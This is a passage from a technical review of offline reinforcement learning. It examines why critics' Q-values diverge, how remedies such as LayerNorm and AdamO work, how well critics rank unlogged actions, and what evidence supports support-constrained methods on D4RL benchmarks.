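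SEEM may also add little to the Q-value curve as a warning of divergence. SEEM and the Q-values rose together on the D4RL tasks, so the eigenvalue gave no obvious advance warning there. In one AntMaze run, the Q-values rose while the eigenvalue of the raw kernel matrix stayed low, and the eigenvalue showed the problem only after the researchers normalised the matrix. SEEM is more useful for explaining divergence and comparing remedies.

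### Stopping divergence without restricting actions

If the cause is an overly strong link between logged pairs and distant ones, changing the network should help even without restricting which actions the agent chooses. Yue and colleagues tried layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which rescales the signals in each hidden layer to a standard mean and spread. They show that the similarity between a logged input and a distant one can grow in proportion to the distance in a two-layer network without LayerNorm, but stays bounded when LayerNorm is added.

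They compared several remedies by adding each to TD3 on the Walker2d medium-expert dataset, again without the lagging target network:

| Addition to TD3 | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Low SEEM and stable Q-values |
| Weight normalisation | Lower SEEM and milder divergence |
| Batch normalisation | Low SEEM at first, then rising, with large swings in Q-values |
| Dropout or weight decay | Little improvement |
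| Imitation of logged actions | Lower SEEM, but a strong pull towards the behaviour policy |

The result for batch normalisation may depend on the implementation. This technique rescales signals using statistics from a batch of inputs, and these statistics differ between the logged actions and the agent's actions. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) finds that using the training-mode statistics at the wrong step greatly increases the average error of the Q-values and the variance of that error.

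LayerNorm also improved agents that were already constrained to imitate the data. Diffusion-QL uses a diffusion model as its actor and trains it both to imitate logged actions and to choose actions with high Q-values. Yue and colleagues varied the weight on imitation in a large AntMaze task. With a weight of 0.5, the agent did well at first, but its Q-values then diverged and its score fell to zero. With a weight of 10, the Q-values were stable but the score stayed at zero, because the agent copied poor data too closely. LayerNorm kept the Q-values stable at a weight of 0.5, and the agent's score stayed high.

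Across six AntMaze datasets, Diffusion-QL's best scores during training averaged 75.4, but its average score near the end of training was 29.6. This gap is typical of agents that learn something useful and later lose it. Adding LayerNorm raised the final average to 73.1, and also sampling successful trajectories more often raised it to 80.8, so LayerNorm accounts for most of the improvement.

In the hardest test, Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine D4RL locomotion datasets, or about 10,000 from a dataset of a million. Removing transitions at random also breaks up trajectories. In a complete trajectory, the next state of one transition is the starting state of another, so training also updates the value of an action at that state. With only 1% of the data, the transition that starts at that next state is usually missing.

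All the algorithms tested diverged on these data, including those with policy constraints or conservative values. Their scores totaled only about 50 to 150 over the nine tasks. LayerNorm raised CQL's total from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. These are large improvements, but the new scores are still modest, at about 33 and 25 per task. With the full datasets, LayerNorm changed the scores very little.

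The TD3 agent with LayerNorm had stable Q-values even though no rule kept its actions inside the support. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that an agent's actions are in the support. It also doesn't show that the Q-values are accurate. According to *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), LayerNorm keeps Q-values within a limit set by the size of the network's weights, even for actions outside the dataset. This limit doesn't depend on the actions' true values. In the earlier example, a normalised critic could estimate the unlogged action's value at 15 throughout training although its true value is 2.

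A policy constraint doesn't guarantee a flat Q-value curve. In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained TD3+BC on D4RL's human demonstrations for the pen task, and the critic's loss exploded despite the algorithm's policy constraint. The same algorithm was stable on Walker2d medium-expert.

Qiao and colleagues extend the eigenvalue test to Adam's momentum, which makes each update depend on earlier ones. The extended test uses a larger matrix to track the current and previous errors, and training is stable if all of the matrix's eigenvalues have a size below 1. For a single transition and a small learning rate, the sign rule still works, so +0.188 means growth and −0.109 means decay. The similarities now account for Adam's separate step size for each weight. Like the earlier theory, the test assumes that training is in a late phase where the targets and gradients barely change, so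 it may come too late to serve as a warning.

The AdamO optimiser adds a correction that keeps the rows or columns of each weight matrix close to perpendicular. It raised TD3+BC's score on the pen task from −4.1 to 83.1. On nine locomotion datasets cut to 10,000 samples, TD3+BC's average rose from 29.6 to 66.1 and IQL's from 47.3 to 53.6. IQL never uses the values of unlogged actions in training, so its improvement suggests that AdamO does more than stop errors in those values from spreading. The scores alone do not show how much of TD3+BC's gain came from preventing divergence.

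### When a falling curve is the warning

A pessimistic algorithm's Q-value curve can reveal problems even when the values don't diverge. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to tune CQL without running intermediate agents, using the average Q-value of the logged state-action pairs, the critic's error on its training targets, and CQL's penalty term.

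If the average Q-value rises and then falls, they diagnose overfitting. After too much training, CQL's penalty can push the values of actions outside the data so low that only the logged actions look good, and the agent returns to imitating the behaviour policy. They recommend choosing the checkpoint at the peak of the curve, or the one after it if the actor learns more slowly than the critic.

If the Q-values don't fall but the training error or the penalty term stays large, the diagnosis is underfitting. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to place up to 35 kinds of object in a tray. Episodes lasted 30 steps, with rewards of 0 or 1, so no two policies could differ in value by more than 30. With 10 or more kinds of object, the training error was between 1 and 2. Multiplying by 30 steps gives a possible error of 30 to 60 in the Q-values, enough to hide any difference between policies.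 A larger actor network and an extra penalty on the critic improved performance with 35 kinds of object.

The researchers then tried the method on real robots. One arm learned to pick up and place an object from 200 recorded attempts, 35% of them successful. The Q-values rose and then fell, and the workflow selected the checkpoint at epoch 50.

| Version | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
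|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| CQL with a correction for overfitting | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The correction limits how much information the critic's internal representation can carry. With it, the Q-values rose and then stayed level, and the later checkpoints all worked well. Nine attempts per checkpoint is a small sample, so the difference between 7 and 4 successes could be due to chance. But the steady decline without the correction fits the diagnosis.

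On another robot, CQL failed in all 12 attempts at each of two tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer. The curves suggested underfitting. With a larger actor network, the robot succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

This way of reading the curve depends on CQL's penalty. In an algorithm without that penalty, the same rise and fall could mean that training is correcting an early overestimate. Kumar and colleagues adapted the workflow to one policy-constraint method, BRAC, but left other algorithms to future work.

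### Early warnings in 2026

An alarm set at the highest possible return detects a problem only after Q-values have exceeded it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, asked whether the early part of a Q-value curve could predict which runs would fail. They studied online agents, mostly SAC, which, unlike offline agents, could still collect corrective data. To make failures common, they used very wide critics without normalisation and several training updates per environment step.

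An automatic guard stopped a run if the critic's loss passed 100 million or the average size of its Q-values passed a million. With four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant within 80,000 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

Bu and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of the average Q-value size rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000. Runs with faster early growth usually stopped earlier. Among pairs of runs whose order could be determined, ranking by growth rate was right 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of inactive units in the network, another common sign of trouble, predicted failure no better than chance.

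Extending the early growth in Q-values as a straight line was a poor way to predict when they would reach the danger level. On Walker2d, the predictions were a median of 32,000 steps too early because growth slowed later. Early growth is therefore more useful for comparing runs with the same settings than for predicting when a particular run will fail.

The guard's thresholds were also very lenient. In a task with rewards of about 3 per step, a Q-value of a million is more than 3,000 times the highest possible return. The Q-values in the stopped runs ended around 100,000. On Walker2d they had typically grown 122-fold since step 15,000, so they were already near 1,000 at that step, probably more than any return the task allows. In 30 of the 33 Walker2d runs that the guard did not stop, Q-values were still rising at the end. Many of these critics may have been badly wrong without meeting the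 definition of failure.

In 155 of 157 stopped runs, the critic's loss crossed its threshold before the Q-values crossed theirs, so the loss is worth plotting too. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do this in offline training by deriving a lower bound on the critic's loss that rises as the actor moves away from the behaviour policy.

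Bu and colleagues also tested LayerNorm on 32 pairs of Walker2d runs with matching seeds. The guard stopped 17 of the runs without LayerNorm and none of the runs with it, but the runs with LayerNorm ended with a lower median return. Yue and colleagues had found that LayerNorm helped offline agents when data were scarce and made little difference when data were plentiful. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in network size, data collection and update rate. They are a reason to check returns even after a remedy has flattened the Q-value curve.

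## Whether the critic ranks unlogged actions above logged ones

The order of a critic's estimates can matter more than their size. If the critic overestimates every action in a state by 100, the actor's choice there doesn't change. In the earlier example, a single inflated estimate leads the actor to the worst action. Lin, Shan and colleagues point out in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that choosing from a fixed set of actions depends only on how the critic ranks them.

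If the critic overestimates every action in a state by 100, its ranking of those actions doesn't change. But at a discount of 0.99, the error adds 99 to the training target of any action that leads to that state, which can make the critic rank that action above better ones a step earlier.

### Comparing random actions with logged ones

In an appendix to the 2020 CQL paper, Kumar and colleagues track whether a critic prefers random actions to logged ones. After k rounds of training they compute

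Δ̂ₖ = E[max over i of Q̂ₖ(s, a′ᵢ) − Q̂ₖ(s, a)],

where (s, a) comes from the log and a′₁ to a′_N are drawn uniformly from all permitted actions. In the example, if the logged action is the one worth 10 and a random draw lands on the third action, that row contributes 15 − 10 = +5. A negative average means that even the highest-rated random action usually ranks below the logged one.

They plotted this statistic for BEAR and CQL on two Hopper datasets. For BEAR, it was positive on both. On hopper-expert, it kept rising during training, and BEAR's return eventually fell. On hopper-medium, it was smaller, and BEAR's return fluctuated but didn't drop suddenly. For CQL, the statistic was generally negative, and the return on hopper-expert didn't fall over the same number of training steps.

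A constrained actor can therefore stay close to the data while its critic still assigns higher values to actions outside it. BEAR's constraint limits which actions enter the training targets, but the critic can still generalise high values to other actions. The value gap doesn't measure this because it covers only the actions the agent chooses, and BEAR's gap on Hopper-medium was only about 4.

CQL changes the order directly. In a critic with a separate entry for each state-action pair, its update is

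Q̂ₖ₊₁(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where μ is the distribution of actions that the penalty lowers, usually close to the current policy. With α at 1, an action that μ picks 90% of the time and the behaviour policy 10% of the time loses 8. If there is only one other action, it gains 0.89. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the gap between the behaviour policy's actions and the policy's actions wider than exact values would make it.

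However, a negative statistic doesn't mean the critic ranks the actions correctly. When an unlogged action is truly better than the logged ones, CQL's penalty works against ranking it higher. Choi and Xu (2026) make this objection in *RankQ* and note that the problem is worst when many of the logged actions are failures.

A positive statistic doesn't always mean the critic is wrong. The hopper-medium actions come from a half-trained policy, so the best of many random actions might be better than some of them. The hopper-expert actions come from a nearly deterministic expert, so random actions should rarely be better. The hopper-expert result is therefore more convincing evidence of a faulty critic, although unstable training could cause both the rise in the statistic and the fall in return.

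### What uniform sampling misses

The highest value among N random actions can be far below the critic's true maximum. Suppose a false peak covers a tenth of each joint's range. Hopper has three joints, so the peak fills a thousandth of the action space, and 1,000 random actions have a 63% chance of hitting it. HalfCheetah has six joints, so the same peak fills a millionth of the space and the chance is 0.1%. An actor that follows the critic's gradient can reach a peak that random sampling almost never finds. Kumar and colleagues had a related problem with CQL's penalty, because sampled estimates of it have high variance when actions have many dimensions.

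Following the critic's gradient is closer to what the actor does. Choi and Xu tried this in a toy task with a two-dimensional action, moving from eight starting actions toward higher values under each critic. With CQL and Cal-QL, a less pessimistic version of CQL, many of the paths led to logged failures instead of logged successes.

Random actions are also easy to rank. In a simulated cube-stacking task, Choi and Xu checked how often critics rated successful actions above four alternatives: slightly noisy copies, very noisy copies, uniformly random actions, and actions taken from unrelated states. CQL and Cal-QL did about as well as the paper's own method, RankQ, on random and very noisy actions, but worse on slightly noisy actions and those from unrelated states. RankQ's lead is unsurprising because it trains on these same comparisons. The test also assumes that changing a successful action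 makes it worse, which Choi and Xu acknowledge is not always true.

A researcher can instead examine the actions the trained actor proposes. Lin and colleagues defined a region covering 95% of the actions expected from a policy that imitates the log. They found that 16.8% of the actions from an actor trained to maximise Q-values fell outside it, compared with 6.8% for pure imitation. The critic tended to rank the outside actions higher. This is better evidence than random sampling that the critic's rankings and the actor's departures from the data are associated, but it doesn't show that the outside actions were worse.

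### How four critics ranked the same candidates

Fu, Wu and Boulet tested the order of values for TD3+BC, CQL, COMBO and IQL, the agents they also used to measure disagreement among dynamics models. The test has four steps:

1. Run the four agents and a near-optimal online TD3 agent to collect test states.
2. In each state, sample several actions from each offline agent, add Gaussian noise, and pool them.
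3. Rank the pool with each offline agent's critic and with the online agent's critic, which serves as the reference.
4. Compare each ranking with the reference.

They used Spearman's rank correlation and top-N accuracy, which measures how well a critic picks out the best action. The table shows the average correlations over five seeds, with each agent's D4RL score in brackets.

| Dataset | TD3+BC | CQL | COMBO | IQL |
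|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.13 (48.9) | −0.01 (46.9) | 0.01 (54.6) | 0.10 (47.4) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 0.05 (45.2) | 0.02 (45.0) | 0.02 (52.2) | 0.02 (44.0) |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 0.07 (89.3) | 0.08 (90.9) | 0.09 (61.5) | 0.03 (88.9) |
| Hopper medium | 0.07 (60.2) | 0.02 (61.2) | 0.05 (92.2) | 0.11 (64.6) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.07 (65.0) | 0.08 (88.3) | 0.14 (96.5) | 0.13 (91.9) |
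| Hopper medium-expert | 0.09 (96.5) | 0.11 (105.2) | 0.16 (77.6) | 0.04 (91.6) |
| Walker2d medium | 0.02 (84.4) | −0.01 (81.2) | −0.01 (81.9) | 0.08 (80.3) |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.10 (77.2) | −0.04 (77.7) | −0.06 (62.1) | 0.10 (73.5) |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.10 (110.2) | 0.09 (104.6) | 0.05 (85.0) | 0.15 (107.7) |

The agent with the best score had the highest correlation on only one of the nine datasets, Hopper medium-replay. On Hopper medium, COMBO scored far higher than IQL, but its correlation was lower and its critic picked the reference's best action less often (4.7% of the time, against 14.9% for IQL's). Fu, Wu and Boulet conclude that a better agent sometimes has a less accurate critic.

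All the correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to ordering about 54 of every 100 pairs correctly, and 0.05 to about 52, compared with 50 for guessing. Correlation also weights every pair equally, while the actor depends mainly on the highest-ranked actions. Which critic looks better can therefore depend on the measure. On Hopper medium-expert, COMBO's critic had a higher correlation than IQL's (0.16 against 0.04) but a lower top-1 accuracy (7.1% against 13.0%).

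Fu, Wu and Boulet then ranked the actions the agents actually chose. They collected 30,000 transitions, had the four agents and a pure imitator each choose an action in every state, and used the reference critic to find the best and worst of the five. An agent whose choices were no better or worse than the others' would rank best in about 20% of states and worst in about 20%. COMBO's action ranked best more often than any other agent's on all nine datasets (24% to 41% of states) and worst more often on eight (21% to 33% across all nine).

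They suggest that this extreme behaviour helps in HalfCheetah and Hopper but makes Walker2d fall over. COMBO's results on Hopper medium-expert don't fit this explanation. COMBO came first in 38% of states and last in 25%, its best balance on any dataset, but still had the lowest score of the four offline agents.

Fu, Wu and Boulet's best evidence about IQL comes from changing its actor, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with high values. They replaced it with an actor that maximises Q-values under a penalty for leaving the data, and kept IQL's way of training the critic, which doesn't depend on the actor. The new agent, RIQL, beat IQL on all nine datasets and scored 91.6 on Hopper medium, almost as much as COMBO. IQL's actor therefore probably caused its low score there, and a critic with a correlation near 0.11 can support a much better agent.

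### Whether the reference can judge these actions

The reference critic may be wrong about actions that the online agent rarely took, and Fu, Wu and Boulet's data suggest that the offline agents often chose such actions. On HalfCheetah, the average squared distance between their actions and the online agent's was between 6.9 and 8.6. These figures must be sums over the six joints, because torques range from −1 to 1 and the average per joint therefore can't exceed 4. For two independent, uniformly random actions, the average summed distance would be only 4. The distances on Hopper and Walker2d were also larger than for random pairs. The online agent explored during training, so its critic had some experience of other actions, but evaluating actions this far from the agent's own choices is a demanding test of the critic's accuracy.

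The online agent's critic, used as the reference, could disagree with an offline critic even if both were exact. The reference estimates the return after an action if the near-optimal online agent takes over, while the offline critic estimates the return if its own, weaker agent continues. In Hopper, a long jump that only the online agent can land might therefore rank highest under the reference and lowest under the offline critic.

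A good critic can also rank actions badly when their values are nearly equal. If three candidate actions have true values of 299.9, 300.0 and 300.1, errors of 1 in the critic's estimates can scramble their order, but choosing the wrong one lowers the return by at most 0.2. The benchmark in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers replay a situation with each of twenty actions. All twenty had equal returns in 126 of 256 cases, so a rank correlation was undefined in those cases.

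Regret is the value of the best candidate action minus the value of the chosen one, so it is small when the two are nearly tied. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) reports it alongside best-action accuracy for this reason. Fu, Wu and Boulet's correlations and accuracies don't measure how much value would be lost by misranking an action, so they are weak evidence that COMBO succeeded despite a harmful ranking.

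### Running the candidates from restored states

A simulator can replace the reference critic. The researcher restores a saved state, takes one candidate action, then follows the policy the critic is meant to evaluate and adds up the discounted rewards. Repeating this for every candidate gives a ranking that doesn't depend on another network. Reusing the same random numbers for each candidate removes some of the noise.

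*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) applied this test to a TD3 critic for controlling a building's ventilation. The simulation was deterministic once the future disturbances were fixed, so one run per candidate was enough. The critic picked the best candidate in only 5 of 10 states, and a later check of 30 states confirmed that its rankings were unreliable. The critic had still been useful for training the TD3 agent.

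*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) ran up to four candidate actions from copies of the same state, with three continuations each, and compared their success rates with the critic's values for the resulting states. The critic correctly ordered 57% of the 195 pairs whose success rates differed. In the quarter of pairs where its values were furthest apart, it ordered 71% correctly.

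Three continuations per action are too few to detect small differences. If two actions both succeed half the time, their measured success rates will differ by chance in 69% of comparisons, and no critic can predict which will be higher. The critic correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action always succeeded and the other never did. The overall figure of 57% therefore probably understates how well it ranks actions whose success rates differ greatly.

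*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) compares a bootstrapped critic with contrastive critics, which learn to distinguish goals that followed an action from unrelated goals. It uses exact values, a screened reference and simulator runs. In a two-dimensional task with known values, all logged actions and the best action for every test goal lay inside a disk. Each critic chose from 256 candidate actions, 71% of which were outside the disk.

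| Selection rule | Average regret | Choices outside the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped critic | 0.078 | 1% |
| Contrastive critic | 0.978 | 94% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |

The contrastive critic ranked unlogged actions above better logged ones so often that choosing at random would have worked better. When it had more candidates to choose from, the action it chose had a higher score but a lower true value.

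For larger tasks, Singh used three separately trained critics as the reference. Singh accepted a task only if the critics agreed well and the differences between candidates were large enough relative to the critics' disagreement. PointMaze, a simple maze task, passed. Mazes with a four-legged robot and a humanoid failed, with average rank correlations between the reference critics of only 0.55 and 0.42, respectively. This is another reason to doubt rankings based on a single reference critic for a simulated body.

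On PointMaze, the bootstrapped critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.90 and the plain contrastive critic's was 0.41. The bootstrapped critic probably benefited from sharing a training method with the reference. When Singh ran the selected actions from 102 restored states and then followed the same policy, the average returns differed by 0.005, too little to distinguish from zero. One better action may matter little if a competent policy chooses the rest. A deployed agent relies on its ranking at every step, so this test can't measure how much the errors would reduce returns over a whole episode.

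Lin and colleagues tested how the critic's ranking affects success over whole episodes by varying how many actions it could choose from. Their actor only imitated the log, and IQL's critic picked the highest-rated of the actor's proposals. In a task with two cubes, the success rate was 5% with one proposal, 69% with two and 77% with four, but fell to 62% with 32. Choosing at random among 32 proposals succeeded 7% of the time, so the critic's ranking was useful. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to unlogged actions with inflated values, which become more likely as the number of proposals grows. Mistakes in ranking ordinary actions could also have contributed.

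Real robots can't return exactly to an earlier state to try a different action, so researchers often check whether a critic gives higher values to successful attempts than to failed ones. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of learning on real robots, warns that a critic can pass such a test by distinguishing easy states from hard ones, even if it can't choose the better action in a given state.

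## Whether support constraints keep agents where their values hold

A critic that ranks some unlogged actions too high does little harm if the agent never considers them. This is the reasoning behind support constraints, and it depends on three claims: the constraint keeps the agent's actions inside the behaviour policy's support, the critic's values are accurate there, and choosing actions by those values therefore raises the return.

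Papers that propose support constraints nearly always measure the agent's return. A few measure whether its actions stay within the data, and even fewer directly test its value estimates. An agent should earn a high return if the constraint keeps its actions within the data and thereby keeps its value estimates accurate, but it can also earn one because its training is stable or because it copies good data.

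### One excellent action among twenty

Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of 20 actions 5% of the time. One action is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing, so copying the log earns 0.5 on average. A distribution constraint might limit the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the behaviour policy to 0.1. If the agent picks the excellent action with probability p and divides the rest evenly, then

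KL = p ln(p / 0.05) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.95).

This reaches 0.1 when p is about 0.17, so the agent earns about 1.7. A support constraint with a cutoff of 1% lets the agent pick the excellent action every time and earn 10. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2019 that if the behaviour policy is close to uniform, an agent held to that policy's probabilities acts almost at random, even when the log contains enough information to do much better.

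Raising the KL limit to 3.0 would also allow the excellent action every time, but the new limit would apply in other states too. Suppose the behaviour policy in one of them takes a certain action once in a thousand times. The 1% cutoff rules that action out, but a KL limit of 3.0 would let the agent take it 53% of the time, although the log has very few examples of it.

However, the support constraint does not protect against errors inside the support. If the critic assigns a value of 12 to one of the worthless actions, the support-constrained agent picks it every time and earns nothing. The agent with the KL limit of 0.1 picks it 17% of the time and earns about 0.4.

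Kumar and colleagues derived a bound with the same trade-off. In slightly simplified form, the agent's expected loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

γ / (1 − γ)² · C · δ + b / (1 − γ).

C grows as the allowed policies visit states that are rare in the log. δ is the error that each round of training adds for allowed actions, and b is the most value the agent can lose in one step because the constraint forbids the best action. Tightening the constraint lowers C and raises b. A support constraint is meant to keep b small while keeping C bounded.

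At a discount of 0.99, the bound multiplies C · δ by 9,900. Even with C at its minimum of 1, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 99. The argument therefore depends heavily on δ being small throughout the support. Kumar and colleagues assumed it was, because a flexible network should fit rare and common actions about equally well. They tried giving rare actions more weight in the critic's training, which should reduce the error in theory, but it made little difference to returns. They didn't compare the critic's accuracy on common and rare actions.

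*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* bounds how much an agent can improve under a distribution constraint. If the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the agent's return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most 2R_max√ε / (1 − γ)². With rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.1, the bound is about 4,500, although no return can exceed 100. The bound is correct, but at ordinary settings it is too loose to explain why a constrained agent fails to improve.

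### BEAR's penalty against a KL penalty

BEAR approximates a support constraint with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It draws a few actions from the agent and a few from a model of the log, and compares them using a similarity function k that falls with distance:

MMD² = average k within the agent's sample + average k within the logged sample − 2 × average k between the samples.

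With many samples, MMD is zero only if the two distributions match, so it would be a distribution constraint. Kumar and colleagues argued that a few samples show roughly where the logged actions lie but not how common each one is. In simulations with one-dimensional bell curves and ten or fewer samples, a uniform distribution over a curve's main range matched the curve about as well as a second set of samples from the curve did. BEAR also performed slightly better with 4 samples than with 10.

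It's less clear that this works when the log has several separate good actions. In the example of drivers who steer around an obstacle by −0.5 or +0.5, the log might contain one action of each kind. With the similarity function exp(−distance/10), which BEAR used on several tasks, MMD² is then 0.048 if the agent always steers by +0.5 and 0.050 if it always drives straight into the obstacle. The agent is therefore penalized almost as much for leaving out one of the drivers' choices as for doing something no driver did.

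To test the penalty, Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL divergence from a fitted model of the behaviour policy and trained on a million transitions from partly trained policies. On Hopper and Walker2d, the KL version's Q-values tended to diverge and its returns were much worse. On HalfCheetah, it did well and learned faster than the MMD version. It also did well in some other cases, such as on data from optimal policies.

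They had expected KL to be the more conservative constraint. An overly conservative constraint would normally make the agent imitate the log, with modest and stable Q-values, so the divergence probably means the KL penalty was failing to keep the agent near the data. The paper also reports that the usual automatic adjustment of the penalty's weight was always unstable. Extensive hand-tuning made the KL version stable, but it still earned less reward than MMD on Hopper and Walker2d. This result after tuning is better evidence that the KL constraint was too restrictive. Neither comparison measured how many of the agents' actions were outside the support.

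Later benchmark scores do not show BEAR's early advantage over BCQ. In 2019 BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin on medium-quality data, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that BCQ's constraint was too strict. In the D4RL scores compiled in the neighbourhood paper, BCQ beats BEAR on all nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, with a total of 647.9 against 308.8. BEAR scores −0.2 on Walker2d medium. These results are weak evidence against support constraints in general, because Wu and colleagues measured the likelihood of BEAR's actions under the logged data and found that BEAR satisfied only a loose constraint.

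### Random data, where every action is covered

In Kumar and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the unconstrained algorithm TD3 often did well on random data but failed on near-optimal data. BCQ did well on optimal data but poorly on random data, where staying close to the behaviour policy means acting randomly. BEAR learned from both kinds of data.

TD3's result is some of the best evidence in the paper that out-of-support actions cause failures, because only the data changed, not the algorithm. But random and near-optimal logs differ in more than their range of actions. An expert's log contains far fewer failures than a random agent's, so it gives the critic little from which to learn low values.

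Data that covers every action also isn't enough for a good return. On D4RL's random datasets, the best scores among the ten methods compared in the neighbourhood paper are 25.4 on HalfCheetah, 31.1 on Hopper and 12.8 on Walker2d. A robot that moves its joints at random rarely gets into a good running posture, so the log contains few examples of what to do from one.

### When the variety of actions differs between states

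Human drivers nearly all stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways. Singh, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (2022) that a distribution constraint of a single strength fails on such data. A constraint strict enough to stop the agent from running red lights also makes it copy hesitant merging, while one loose enough to allow better merging also allows actions at the red light that no driver in the data took.

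Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a maze of wide rooms and narrow hallways on a 24-by-16 grid. The behaviour policy always moved towards the goal in the hallways but moved away from it about 80% of the time in the rooms. CQL and AWR, which imitates logged actions with more weight on the better ones, failed at every constraint strength shown. They copied the bad moves and got stuck in the rooms when the constraint was strong, and hit the hallway walls when it was weak. Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, succeeded 80% of the time.

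ReDS changes CQL's penalty. CQL raises the values of all logged actions, including bad ones that happen to be common. ReDS trains a second distribution ρ to find actions that are common in the log but have low estimated values, and adds them to the actions whose values the penalty lowers:

penalty = ½ average Q under π + ½ average Q under ρ − average Q of logged actions.

In the rooms, this offsets much of the boost CQL gives to the common bad moves, so the agent can choose the rarer good move. Actions outside the support get no boost from the log, and the penalty still lowers their values if the agent favours them. ReDS uses the critic's values for logged actions to find the bad ones, so it also assumes those values are roughly right.

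For larger tests, Singh and colleagues built new AntMaze datasets. In the "noisy" datasets, the behaviour policy is more random in some regions of the maze than in others. In the "biased" ones, it favours particular routes in some regions. To check that these datasets differed from D4RL, they trained a CQL agent and measured the standard deviation, across states, of its divergence from the behaviour policy. This was 18 for the noisy data and 9 for the biased data, but only 2 for the two D4RL datasets they checked.

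| New AntMaze dataset | BEAR | EDAC | IQL | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 0 | 0 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 0 | 0 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 0 | 0 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 0 | 0 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS beat CQL clearly on the noisy data but not on the biased data. Results on simulated robot tasks followed a similar pattern. On a pick-and-place task, where the divergence varied greatly, ReDS raised the success rate from 6.5% to 15.1%. On a difficult sorting task with even more variation, the success rate rose from 6.1% to 23.1%. On an easier sorting task with little variation, CQL succeeded 31.2% of the time and ReDS 31.4%. ReDS also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with data from mixtures of two and five policies.

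The benefit thus appeared mainly where the theory predicted it, which is more convincing than a higher average score. However, the measure of variation depends partly on how the CQL agent behaves, as well as on the data. Each AntMaze score comes from three seeds, and the researchers used real returns to pick the best checkpoint for every method.

BEAR and EDAC, which Singh and colleagues count as support-constraint methods, scored zero on all four new AntMaze datasets. Uneven action variety alone can't explain these zeros, because BEAR also scored between 0 and 8 on D4RL's original medium and large mazes. A method can therefore be classed as a support constraint and still fail to train a working agent.

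Singh and colleagues also propose that distribution constraints do well on D4RL because its data come from policies whose actions vary by similar amounts in every state, so one constraint strength can suit all states. ReDS still scored higher than CQL on five of six D4RL locomotion datasets, with a total of 550.3 against 523.5. The average gain is a modest 4.5 points per dataset, but it suggests that some of ReDS's advantage doesn't depend on action variation differing between states.

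### Returns on D4RL, and the evidence beside them

Later methods try to enforce the support constraint more accurately or avoid modelling the support. The neighbourhood paper's algorithm, ANQ, sets the permitted distance from each logged action to ε · exp(−αA), where A is the logged action's advantage, its value relative to the average for that state. ANQ therefore searches more widely around poor logged actions than around good ones. The table combines scores on nine locomotion datasets (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert) and D4RL's six AntMaze datasets.

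| Method | Locomotion total | AntMaze total |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 120.2 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 218.0 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 392.4 |
| SPOT (2022) | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| OSC (2025) | 818.2 | 374.3 |
| ANQ (2025) | 808.2 | 441.6 |
| ACPO (2026) | 802.7 | 432.0 |

All four newer methods beat the older three on locomotion by roughly 8 to 13 points per dataset. On AntMaze, SPOT and OSC scored lower than IQL, which trains its critic only on logged actions.

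Differences of a few dozen points in these totals may mean little. CQL's AntMaze total is 218.0 in the SPOT paper but 317.4 in the ACPO paper, a larger difference than any among the four newer methods. When Wu and colleagues removed a step that rescales SPOT's Q-values, its locomotion total rose from 773.0 to 793.8, so this small implementation change closes nearly half the gap to OSC. They also chose SPOT's constraint weight for each dataset by running agents in the real environment. The older methods' locomotion scores came from an earlier paper.

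Scores can't show which claims in the chain hold, so the next table lists the direct evidence that accompanies them.

| Method | Actions inside the support | Accurate values there |
|---|---|---|
| BEAR | Inferred at first; later likelihood tests found a loose constraint | Compared with real returns on two tasks |
| ReDS | Inferred from the training rule | Inferred from return |
| SPOT | Measured as likelihood at logged states | Inferred from return |
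| ANQ | Inferred from the training rule | Size of Q-values plotted |
| OSC | Inferred from the training rule | Inferred from return |
| ACPO | Average likelihood used in training | Inferred from return |
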